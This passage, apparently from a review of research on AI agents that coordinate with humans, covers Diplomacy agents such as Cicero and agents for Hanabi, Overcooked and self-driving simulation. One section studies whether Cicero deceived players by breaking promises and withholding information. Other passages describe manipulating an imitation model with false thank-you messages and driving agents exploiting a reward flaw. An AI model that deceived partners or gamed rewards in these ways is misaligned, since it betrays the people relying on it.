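The experts split differently on Diplodocus-High. Expert 2 considered it strong and praised it for letting a weak ally survive when it could easily have attacked. Expert 3 thought it was good at forming alliances but slow to adapt, because it kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined. Expert 1 found its play practical, boring and uncooperative, rated it slightly weaker than BRBot, and would have liked working with it least of the four agents.

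The experts saw different games, so their disagreements may reflect the agents' uneven play as much as their own standards, and seven games per agent are too few to tell. Two of the three experts chose Diplodocus-High as the most human-like, which fits training that kept it closer to human play, but this sample is also small. An expert could also prefer a partner that wasn't reliable. Expert 1 chose Diplodocus-Low as a partner partly because its reasons for changing sides seemed predictable and might be exploitable.

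The comments on BRBot give some support to the theory about best responses. Expert 2 thought that it succeeded mostly when its neighbours made severe mistakes, as one would expect of an agent trained against a policy that blunders too often. Expert 1 rated its tactics as at least human level, but found that it made its offers of cooperation meaningless by sending them to every other power at once. It then attacked when an opportunity arose. Expert 3 saw it support other players' moves that put its own centres at risk.

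## Cicero and the problem of negotiating in human language

In ordinary Diplomacy, players talk before every turn, so an agent has to share their language as well as their habits of play. Language is an especially clear example of a convention, because a word can mean anything as long as speaker and listener agree. Agents rewarded only for completing a task together have no reason to keep to English. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's speaker-and-listener game, separately trained pairs invented codes that other pairs couldn't understand. Even agents that start out writing English can drift away from it.

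### An early experiment in bargaining

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to bargain in English. Two players must divide five to seven books, hats and balls that both can see. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole set is worth 10 to each player. The players exchange messages until one declares a deal, then each separately enters the division they agreed on. If the entries differ or the players give up, both score zero. The researchers collected 5,808 of these conversations between people and trained a network to imitate them.

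The imitation model wrote fluently but compromised too readily, so the researchers trained it further by reinforcement learning, in conversations with a second copy of itself. When they updated both copies, the language diverged from human language. They therefore updated only one copy and kept the other fixed. The updated copy could gain no reward by inventing a private code, because its partner had learned only from people. After every four reinforcement updates, the researchers made one update on the human conversations, which served much the same purpose as an anchor policy.

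This kept the language close to English, but the gains in bargaining didn't carry over to people. Against the imitation model, the trained agent scored 7.1 and its partner 4.2. With people it scored 4.3, slightly below the imitation model's 4.7. One reason is that people walked away from it more often, reaching a deal in 67% of conversations, compared with 77% for the imitation model. The agent tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked better on the imitation model than on people. Training had exploited a weakness specific to the imitation model, as a best response to an imitation policy does in Diplomacy.

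### Cicero's dialogue model

Cicero, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues built for Diplomacy with messages, avoids language drift by separating planning from dialogue. A planner chooses the moves, using networks trained by reinforcement learning. A dialogue model trained only to imitate people writes the messages. No reward changed how it used words, so its training didn't push it toward a private code.

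The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it first on internet text and then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webdiplomacy.net. It predicts the next message from the board, recent orders, the conversation so far and the sender's rating. During play, Cicero always sets this rating to the top fifth of players so that the model imitates better players.

A model with only these inputs could write a plausible message about a plan that Cicero wasn't following. The dialogue model therefore also receives an *intent*, a set of planned orders for the sender and the recipient. If the plan is to convoy an English army to Belgium, the model might generate a request for France to support the convoy. A different plan for the same position might lead it to generate an offer to support France into Belgium.

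Human messages don't come labelled with intents, and the orders players eventually gave are an unreliable substitute, because players lie and change their minds. The researchers trained another network to predict orders from conversations, leaving out the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied. To label a message, they cut the conversation at that point and added a line in which the players confirmed their orders. The network then predicted what the two would do if they had just agreed. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, tested the labels on 194 messages they had annotated by hand. The predicted orders included the right ones 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

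Two expert players, who also co-authored the paper, rated messages for 126 positions without knowing which model had written each message. They judged 93% of the messages written with intents to be consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 83% of those written without intents. They considered 37% of the messages written with intents notably good, compared with 29% of those written without.

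### Why imitation misreads messages

The planner has to predict how a conversation will affect people's moves. An imitation model trained on human games can make this prediction, but it learns only which messages and moves occur together, not which messages cause which moves.

Brown and colleagues give an example in which the agent plays England. Their imitation model first gave a 94% probability to convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the model now gave Belgium an 85% probability. In human games, players rarely send such thanks without an agreement, so the model treated the message as evidence of one. Anyone who noticed this could control the agent by thanking it for moves it had never agreed to make.

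Cicero still uses the imitation model, but as the anchor policy in piKL, the penalized search that Jacob and colleagues developed. Messages change the anchor, and the search then weighs the value of each move. A false thank-you can raise the probability that the anchor gives to England moving to Belgium without making that move any better for England.

### Planning with the conversation in the anchor

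Private conversations complicate the search. If Italy and Austria secretly agree on an attack, France can't respond to the agreement. Cicero therefore runs a separate search for each of the other six players. In each search, it bases the anchor policies for itself and that player on their conversation. It then runs 256 rounds of DiL-piKL, with six penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.3. The remaining five players follow a policy from self-play that doesn't use messages.

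The result is six separate predictions, but players who talk to each other coordinate their moves. Suppose that France is equally likely to move to Ruhr or Munich, and Germany is equally likely to support either move. If the two choices are treated as independent, each of the four combinations has probability 0.25, and the predicted chance of a match is only 50%. Cicero corrects this with a policy that has learned how players' orders are correlated. If that policy gives each matching pair a probability of 0.45 and each mismatch 0.05, Cicero multiplies the weight of each matching pair by $0.45/0.25=1.8$ and the weight of each mismatch by $0.05/0.25=0.2$. The predicted chance of a match rises to 90%, although Cicero has read none of the messages between the two players.

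Finally, Cicero chooses its own action $a_i$ by maximizing

$$u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i})+\lambda\log\tau_i(a_i),\qquad\lambda=0.003,$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the corrected prediction for the other players and $\tau_i$ is the anchor based on Cicero's conversations. This is the KL penalty again, because always playing one action produces a divergence of $\log(1/\tau_i(a_i))$.

In the false thank-you example, suppose the other 15% of the probability goes to Norway. The penalty then favours Belgium by $0.003\times\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx0.005$, so Cicero still goes to Norway if that is worth over about half a percentage point more in score than Belgium. When two actions are worth nearly the same, the penalty makes Cicero prefer the one that fits what it has told other players. The penalty weight of 0.003 is 30 times the weight Diplodocus used for its own moves after the first turn, although the two agents'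 anchors differ.

### Values from self-play without conversation

The planner's value network came from self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. Simulating conversations in millions of positions would have been far too expensive, so the training games had no messages. The researchers instead used a single anchor for the orders of all seven players together. In human games, allies often match their moves because they have talked, and this anchor preserves the pattern. If $a$ is the joint action of all the players, the penalized policy is

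$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i Q_i(a_i)/\lambda\Big).$$

The researchers compared this with the earlier method of penalizing each player separately. Against six imitation agents that coordinated their moves, an agent with the new value network scored 55%, while one with a network from the earlier method scored 47%. Among agents that searched independently, the new network scored 22% and the old one 26%. In each case, the better network was the one trained with the kind of cooperation used in the test.

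### From the board to a message

The Cicero paper illustrates the whole process with a game in which Cicero plays Austria. It has proposed an alliance to Italy, and Italy has asked for support into Bulgaria in return. The reply takes shape as follows:

1. The imitation model reads the board and the conversation and suggests orders for each player. Cicero adds suggestions from its self-play policy and keeps the 35 candidates per player that are most likely under the anchor.
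2. The planner predicts the other players' policies and chooses Cicero's own orders, which include moving an army from Vienna to Bohemia.
3. The planner chooses the orders to propose to Italy. It considers orders that Italy is reasonably likely to follow and that a person might plausibly suggest at this point, and picks the ones that are best for Cicero. Here, Italy's army in Tyrolia supports the move to Bohemia.
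4. The dialogue model receives both sets of orders as its intent and writes candidate messages.
5. Filters reject unsuitable candidates, and Cicero sends one that remains. In the example, it tells Italy that it has ordered Serbia to support the Italian move from Greece to Bulgaria.

Each new message, sent or received, leads Cicero to plan again. At the end of the turn, it plays its most recent plan.

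Filters block many of Cicero's candidate messages. In its games with people, sixteen classifiers trained to distinguish human messages from corrupted ones blocked 53% of the candidates. Another filter blocked 19% because they made the planned orders seem less likely. A third filter estimates how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidates and discards the worst three if the expected scores differ enough. It is meant to stop Cicero from, for example, telling an opponent which province it is about to attack. Expected score therefore influences what Cicero says through this filter and the choice of intents, but it never changes the dialogue model.

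### Forty games in an online league

Between August and October 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero anonymously in a league on webdiplomacy.net. It played 40 games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The top player in that group averaged 35% over 11 games.

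The statement that Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average adds nothing to the first figure, since the six other players in each game share whatever Cicero doesn't win. The conditions matter more. Each negotiation lasted only five minutes, which left players little time to examine odd messages. Cicero sometimes contradicted itself, and the researchers suspect that the time pressure helped hide this. The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that these particular games included an agent. One person voiced a suspicion after a game. The result shows that Cicero played fast games well against people who assumed it was human.

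### Did Cicero win by strategy or by communication?

Cicero's league results reflect both its moves and its negotiation. To isolate the effect of negotiation, the researchers compared Cicero's final orders with those it would have given before any conversation that turn. They counted the times Cicero or another power ordered a support and the other made the supported move. This happened 2.6 times per game with the final orders and 2.1 times with the earlier ones, so talking improved coordination. The human players in these games averaged 3.5.

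Brown and colleagues also tested changed versions of Cicero, each playing alone among six imitation agents that read and wrote messages:

| Version of Cicero | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% |
| Uses no intents and no filters | 35.5% |
| Uses a value network trained only on human games | 25.8% |

Against imitation agents, sending messages seems to raise Cicero's score a great deal, whatever the messages say. Removing the intents and filters, which experts had found useful, didn't lower the score. Brown and colleagues explain that friendly messages and friendly moves go together in human games, so an imitation agent cooperates with anyone who writes often. Among six copies of Cicero, the talkative version scored only 15.7%, slightly above parity. The imitation agents were therefore a poor substitute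 for people in measuring the effect of negotiation.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, argue that Cicero wins mainly through strategy. They first ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other, but only three could send messages. In some games, these three used ordinary language. In others, only messages about moves got through, or the program replaced every message with a random one from an old game. The most useful kind of communication gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France rather than Russia gained it 2.8 centres. But copies of Cicero already plan the same way, so they may have less to gain from talking than people do.

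The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the games. Since its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before the conversation. An attempt counted as successful if one player suggested an order that wasn't in another's plan and the other player then gave it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9% of its attempts. These figures come from an automatic detector that missed more than a quarter of the successful attempts, but the difference is large.

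This time the players knew that bots were in the game, and most learned to recognize them. The lower persuasion rate may therefore partly reflect distrust of a machine rather than the quality of its arguments. Overall, the evidence suggests that planning contributed more than eloquence to Cicero's victories. It doesn't show that Cicero could have done as well without sending messages, because neither team reports games in which it stayed silent while the people around it negotiated with each other.

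### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", mainly because it bases each message on the orders it intends to give at that moment. Peter Park and colleagues disagreed in *AI Deception*, a 2024 survey that presents Cicero as an example of a system that learned to deceive. They describe a game in which Cicero promised to protect England while planning with Germany to attack it.

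Part of the disagreement concerns what counts as deception. Cicero's design discourages false statements about its current orders, though the dialogue model can still produce messages that contradict its plan, and the filters miss some of them. But Cicero can also make a promise that matches its plan, change the plan after another conversation, and break the promise without telling anyone. It withholds information by design, since one of its filters discards messages that would reveal too much. When it suggests orders to another player, it chooses the ones that suit Cicero best among those the player might accept. An ally who expects a warning before an attack could reasonably feel deceived by any of this, even if every message matched Cicero's plan when it was sent.

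Wongkamjan and colleagues measured a narrower kind of deception, in which a player commits to an order in a message and then doesn't give it. They found this in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the cases their detector flagged were real, and it couldn't recognize broken alliances or promises about later turns. The detector would therefore miss most of Park and colleagues' example.

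The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1% of messages from other people. Their suspicions were unreliable, since they correctly identified just five lies in 2,276 messages between humans. Accidental contradictions between messages could also look like lies, which would make Cicero seem less honest than its intentions were.

People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5%), compared with 45 of their messages to other people (about 2%). An agent that is compatible with people who think it is human may therefore face different behaviour once they know it is not.

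### Language models as Diplomacy players

Cicero used a language model to write messages and smaller networks to choose moves. In 2025, researchers tried having language models choose the moves as well.

Xu and colleagues trained DipLLM, a no-press agent, to reproduce piKL-hedge's policies, so it remains tied to human play. A language model can't list every combination of orders, so DipLLM chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen. The researchers proved that if each step follows its target exactly, the combined result equals the penalized policy for all units together. They put DipLLM's training data at 1.5% of Cicero's, though they had to estimate Cicero's data from its use of computing hardware. DipLLM outperformed Cicero in the pool test, but all agents there ran without search, so Cicero lacked the planner that chose its moves in the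 league.

Other researchers use general-purpose models with no Diplomacy training. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only three models, o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o, could finish even a minimal single-player version of the game. How the program describes the board seems to matter a great deal. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave each model a text that listed its legal orders, nearby units and the shortest routes to supply centres. With this help, models with 24 billion parameters could complete full games with negotiation.

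Instructions also had a large effect. When the researchers urged the models to attack, Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 59% to 24%, and Devstral-Small, another small model, won nine of ten games as France instead of three. Imitating human text had evidently not given these models a settled style of play.

In the main benchmark, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher, although between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi-K2 when players could not send messages, but when they could, its lead was small enough to be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory.

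These models learned to write from human text, but nothing in the benchmark keeps their moves close to human play. Since the opponents are all copies of one small model, a high score is only weak evidence that a model would make a good ally for people.

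## Tests of the idea in Hanabi, Overcooked and driving

Most of the evidence from Diplomacy comes from one company's agents. Other researchers have run into the same problem in the card game Hanabi, the cooking game Overcooked and simulated traffic, and some argue that agents can learn to work with people without any human data. They usually study *zero-shot coordination*, in which an agent is paired with a partner it has never trained with and can't agree on anything with beforehand.

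### Two cooperative games

Hanabi is a card game in which all players share one score. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. The cards have five colours and ranks from 1 to 5, and the team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25. The team starts with eight hint tokens. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to tell the partner which of their cards have a certain colour or rank. Three wrong plays end the game, normally with a score of zero.

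Hints in Hanabi are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair using the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". Agents trained by self-play can score highly with such conventions, but *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes that their conventions often fail with partners trained separately.

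In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many dishes as they can. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced a simplified version as a test. Agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a model that imitated people.

### Other-play: ignoring arbitrary labels

Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match scores 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Ordinary self-play usually settles on one of the nine, because copies of the same agent can learn to pull the same lever every time. Strangers can't tell the nine apart, so if both choose among them, they match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They do much better by both pulling the tenth lever, which scores 0.9 every time.

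*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) turns this reasoning into a training method. If $J$ is the team's expected score and $\phi$ a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, the agent's policy $\pi$ should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi,\phi(\pi))\big].$$

In Hanabi, $\phi$ shuffles the five colours. The private code for "blue" then stops working in training, because the partner may receive the hint as "red" or "green". Shuffling colours doesn't disrupt conventions about ranks or card positions, so two training runs can still develop different ones. The designer must also know the game's symmetries in advance, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that these are computationally hard to find.

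Cui and colleagues report that other-play improved scores both with people and with other agents. In the test with people, teams kept their points after losing all three lives, so the scores are not comparable with those of later experiments.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues compared an other-play agent with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules based on common human conventions. Teams scored about equally well with either agent, but the human players clearly preferred SmartBot, possibly because they had to adapt more to the learned agent, which a team score would not measure.

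### Off-belief learning: starting from literal meaning

Off-belief learning removes private codes in a different way. The level-1 agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it learns only the literal content of a hint. The level-2 agent assumes that a level-1 agent chose those actions, and so on. According to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), each level has a unique optimal policy given the beliefs from the level below, so separate training runs should reach the same policy.

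Suppose the game has just begun, only 1s are playable, and the partner hints that a card is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so a level-1 agent, ignoring the cards it can see, gives the card a 30% chance of being playable and keeps it. A level-2 agent can reason that a sensible partner prefers to give hints about useful cards, which raises its estimate. Higher levels therefore reintroduce conventions, but only those that follow from reasoning about literal meaning.

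In three-player Hanabi, every level did better than other-play, both with separately trained partners and with Clone Bot, which imitates human players. However, the method doesn't capture how people discard, which depends on being as predictable as possible.

More reasoning does not clearly bring off-belief agents closer to people. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compared the conventions of human players and off-belief agents by finding situations in which plays succeeded more often than expected from the literal information. On the conventions that both groups shared, people were not significantly closer to level-5 agents than to level-2 agents.

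### Fictitious co-play: training with varied partners

Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, varied the training partners rather than the conventions. They trained several agents by self-play and saved copies of each at different stages, from beginner to expert. A new agent then learned a best response to the whole collection. If some of its partners circle the kitchen clockwise and others anticlockwise, the new agent can't rely on either habit and has to watch what its partner does.

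Paired with people it had not trained with, this agent scored significantly higher in Overcooked than agents trained by self-play or alongside a changing population. It also outscored an agent trained as a best response to an imitation policy, and people strongly preferred it to all the others. This is direct evidence that an agent trained without human data can work better with people than one trained with it. However, the comparison did not include self-play with a KL penalty, and an agent trained only against an imitation policy can overfit to it, as BRBot's results in Diplomacy suggested.

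The method can prepare an agent only for habits that its training partners have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so every self-play partner learns to cook onions. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it.

A later method, CoMeDi, generates strategies that work badly with one another, so that the partners follow conventions that actually differ. In the user study in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and CoMeDi was the only agent they did better with ($p=0.045$).

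### Human data in Hanabi

The KL penalty also works in Hanabi, at least when programs play with each other. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player games and added a search that estimates the value of each move by playing out the rest of the game many times, assuming that the partner follows the imitation policy. The penalty weights are larger than in Diplomacy because the maximum score is 25 in Hanabi instead of 1.

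| Penalty weight | Human moves predicted | Score when one player searches | Score when both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search (imitation) | 63.6% | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.4 | 22.9 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.8 | 23.4 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| 0 | 25.3% | 22.8 | 20.0 |

When both players search, each wrongly assumes that its partner is following the imitation policy. The last two columns show the effect of this mistake, which the Diplomacy experiments did not isolate. It lowers the team's score by almost three points when there is no penalty. A penalty keeps both players close enough to the imitation policy for the assumption to remain useful, and a second searcher then raises the score.

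Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, then tested the idea with people. Their agent, piKL3, uses the penalty in three places:

1. Penalized search generates games at several strengths, and a network learns from them to imitate players of different skill.
2. The agent learns a best response to this network, with a small penalty for departing from the original imitation policy.
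3. During a game, a strongly penalized search looks for serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

The comparison agent was an ordinary best response to the imitation policy. Each of 56 testers, from newcomers to experts, played one game with each agent and one with a human expert. The researchers hid which players were agents by giving everyone random names and making the agents pause before moving.

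| Testers | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 was a better partner for this mixed group than the human experts. Its lead of 2.6 points is only about 1.4 standard errors if the averages are treated as independent, so the result is only suggestive. The experts averaged 23.1 with each other, probably because they knew the same few sets of conventions from online forums, but did poorly with people who didn't know those conventions.

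The two agents were too close to tell apart in this experiment, so the researchers had experts play repeatedly with both. PiKL3 averaged 22.2 over 113 games, and the ordinary best response averaged 21.2 over 111 ($p=0.097$). The share of perfect games was 32% with piKL3 and 23% with the other agent ($p=0.058$). Both agents learned from the same human games, so the comparison measures what the penalty adds when human data are already available. The evidence that it helps is modest.

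No agent trained without human data took part. Hu and colleagues note that such agents score around 16 with an imitation policy, compared with about 23 for their two agents. They don't consider this a fair comparison, because the ordinary best response had trained with that kind of partner.

### Self-play drivers with a human anchor

Driving is also a mixed-motive game, because each driver wants to reach a destination and all of them do better if they agree on who goes first. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated cars on nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise, and the simulator removed it if it crashed or left the road. The researchers left road rules and safe distances out of the reward so that the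 cars would have to learn them from the human data.

The anchor policy learned by imitating only 30 minutes of driving. The penalty uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$, the reverse of the direction in the Diplomacy work, so it mainly discourages the agent from dropping actions that humans take. The table shows results on 10,000 new scenes, first with the same policy controlling every car and then with it controlling one car among recorded human drivers.

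| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | Goals reached among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play alone | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

The pattern resembles DORA's. Cars trained by self-play alone looked safe among copies of themselves, but their collision rate tripled among human drivers. The penalty cut that rate almost in half, and the cars reached their goals more often. In the scenes that Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched, the penalized cars kept more distance from others. An unpenalized car can safely drive very close to its copies because they all react the same way. However, the penalty also raised the share of cars leaving the road from 7.0% to 9.3%, partly because the anchor had learned from imperfect data.

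The recorded drivers follow their original paths whatever the agent does. They can't brake to avoid a crash or respond to a signal, so the test measures whether the agent anticipates human behaviour, not how people would behave around it.

### Gigaflow: human-like driving without human data

The strongest evidence against the need for an anchor comes from Gigaflow, a driving simulator from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train one policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving among its own copies. The training included no human driving. The policy beat the best previous specialist programs on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without training on any of them.

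On nuPlan the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and the researchers attributed none of them to its driving. On Waymax it had 187 in 44,097 scenes. Simulated traffic caused more than half of those in ways the agent couldn't avoid, such as a car swerving into it, and in most of the rest the agent was already touching something when the scene began. The researchers judged that the policy could have avoided five. It also scored 0.62 on a measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, ahead of several models trained on recordings.

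If self-play tends to produce alien conventions, this policy should have failed, and the test partly explains why it didn't. The scenes in nuPlan and Waymax come from human driving, but the other cars follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe gap. In Waymax these cars keep to the paths of human drivers, while in nuPlan they follow the centre of the lane. An agent with odd habits can drive more easily among cars that brake for it than among recorded cars that don't. Good results in this traffic are therefore weaker evidence of compatibility with people than the paper's phrase "amidst human drivers" suggests.

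The training also contained a lot of information about how people drive. The agents earned rewards for staying centred in and aligned with their lane, and lost points for running red lights, ignoring stop signs and accelerating too hard. The map and the reward therefore largely determined which side of the road the agents used, whereas self-play agents in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game chose a side at random. This would also explain how one policy could handle nuPlan's scenes from both left-hand and right-hand traffic.

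The reward and the map leave many things undecided, such as who gives way when two lanes merge, so Gigaflow relied on varied agents. Each agent had its own random weights for the parts of the reward, which the other agents couldn't see. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Like fictitious co-play, this variety prevented the policy from depending on a single kind of partner.

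Later work helps to separate the effects of these ingredients from the effect of more training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained planners by self-play for $10^{11}$ steps, once with a bare reward and once with added terms for comfort and lane alignment. More training alone did not close the gap between driving among copies of themselves and driving among rule-based cars, and the paper credits Gigaflow's success to its randomized rewards. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) built on Gigaflow's ideas to train a policy for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The resulting drivers almost always turned from the correct lane, but they disregarded stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights, and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. They fell short of Gigaflow's results, so its method is not easy to repeat.

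### A little human data instead of a detailed reward

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked whether a small anchor could replace this work. They count nine individually tuned terms in Gigaflow's reward, which its designers call minimalistic. Their own agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for crashing or leaving the road. Training ran for 20 billion steps, compared with 140 million in the 2024 study.

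Among recorded human drivers, a car trained by self-play alone caused collisions in 2.1% of scenes. Adding an anchor trained on 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7%. But the car left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%, so the share of scenes it completed without any accident barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. An anchor trained on 30 hours of driving raised that share to 97.6%. A poor model of human driving can be worse than none, as an anchor trained on only ten minutes lowered the share to 94.1%.

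In 2024, when Cornelisse and Vinitsky controlled only the car that had made the recording, an agent trained by self-play alone collided in 28% of their training scenes. In 2026, the corresponding rate for the unpenalized agent was 2.7%, on new scenes. The two studies differ in simulator, reward, number of training scenes and length of training, so the cause is uncertain. But most of the improvement came without human data, which left the penalty much less to correct.

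*TerraZero* (2026) argues that a penalty anchoring self-play to human data ties behaviour to the recorded demonstrations and prevents free exploration beyond them.

### When an anchor matters

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate what makes human data necessary, but the results suggest three conditions.

Anchoring to human play matters more when a task has many incompatible conventions. Hanabi's hints and Diplomacy's support orders can carry almost any agreed meaning, and agents from separate training runs often do badly together in both games. If the alternatives differ only in their labels, as nine of the ten levers do, other-play can solve the problem without human data.

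Regularizing toward human play matters more when partners have little chance to adapt. A cook in Overcooked can see a partner coming and step aside, and a driver can brake when another car fails to give way. Training with varied partners teaches an agent to make such corrections. In no-press Diplomacy, allies discover that a support order didn't match the intended move only after it has failed, and by then they may have lost the province.

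An anchor is most useful where no rule determines the choice. Traffic law and road markings record many human conventions, which Gigaflow's designers could turn into rewards. SmartBot's programmer similarly wrote Hanabi conventions into its rules. Both agents therefore relied on knowledge of what people do, without using recordings of them. Diplomacy has no comparable rule book for support orders, so recorded games are the most practical source of that knowledge.

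## How much new play the penalty allows

The KL penalty discourages conventions that humans don't use, but it also discourages good moves that people have never tried. How much new play it rules out depends on the penalty weight, which moves the agent considers, and whether a move needs another player's cooperation.

### New tactics and new conventions

Some moves succeed because of the rules alone. In the game where an early agent misjudged its French army in Tyrolia, Austria's winning orders dislodged that army and left Piedmont as its only retreat. France had just moved another army into Piedmont, so the dislodged one had to disband. Austria needed nobody's agreement for this, so a tactic like it can work the first time somebody uses it, even if it is new to everyone at the table.

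A new convention helps a player only if others follow it. Ordering an impossible convoy to Switzerland, for example, works as a draw proposal only if the other players know the signal.

Suppose that two allies each gain four percentage points of score when they coordinate in the usual way, five when they coordinate in a new way, and nothing when they mismatch. If a share $q$ of possible allies uses the new way, switching to it pays only when

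$$5q>4(1-q),\qquad\text{that is, when } q>\tfrac{4}{9}.$$

The new convention is 25% better than the old one, but players who adopt it do worse until almost half of the other players have adopted it too. Even a convention twice as good would need a third of them to adopt it first.

### The price of a rare move

If an agent always plays action $a$, its policy gives that action probability 1 and the KL divergence has only one term. The penalty is therefore

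$$\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\lambda\ln\frac{1}{\tau(a)}.$$

The table gives this price in percentage points of score, for the four penalty weights that Diplodocus uses to predict other players.

| Human probability of the move | $\lambda=0.0001$ | $\lambda=0.001$ | $\lambda=0.01$ | $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 92 |
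| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 138 |

With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty for always playing a one-in-a-million move is 1.38 games, more than the agent could gain by winning. The agent could still play the move occasionally, but even if the move turned certain defeat into certain victory, the best penalized policy would play it only about 2% of the time. With $\lambda=0.0001$, Diplodocus's usual weight for its own moves, the penalty for always playing it is only 0.0014 of a game.

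The penalty rises slowly with rarity, by only $4.6\lambda$ for a move 100 times rarer, but in direct proportion to the weight $\lambda$. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its famous move 37 in the second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. On Diplomacy's scale, the penalty for a move that rare would be 0.09 percentage points at the lowest weight in the table and 92 at the highest.

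These figures compare the novel move with playing exactly like the anchor. Against one ordinary move $b$, the novel move becomes the likelier choice once its estimated advantage exceeds $\lambda\ln(\tau(b)/\tau(a))$, which is slightly less than the figures above. By either comparison, the penalty on Diplodocus's own moves hardly restrains new tactics after the first turn. The errors in its value network are probably larger than 0.14 percentage points.

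### Moves that the search never considers

A low price is no help if the move isn't among the 30 or fewer candidates that piKL-HedgeBot and Diplodocus weigh for each player.

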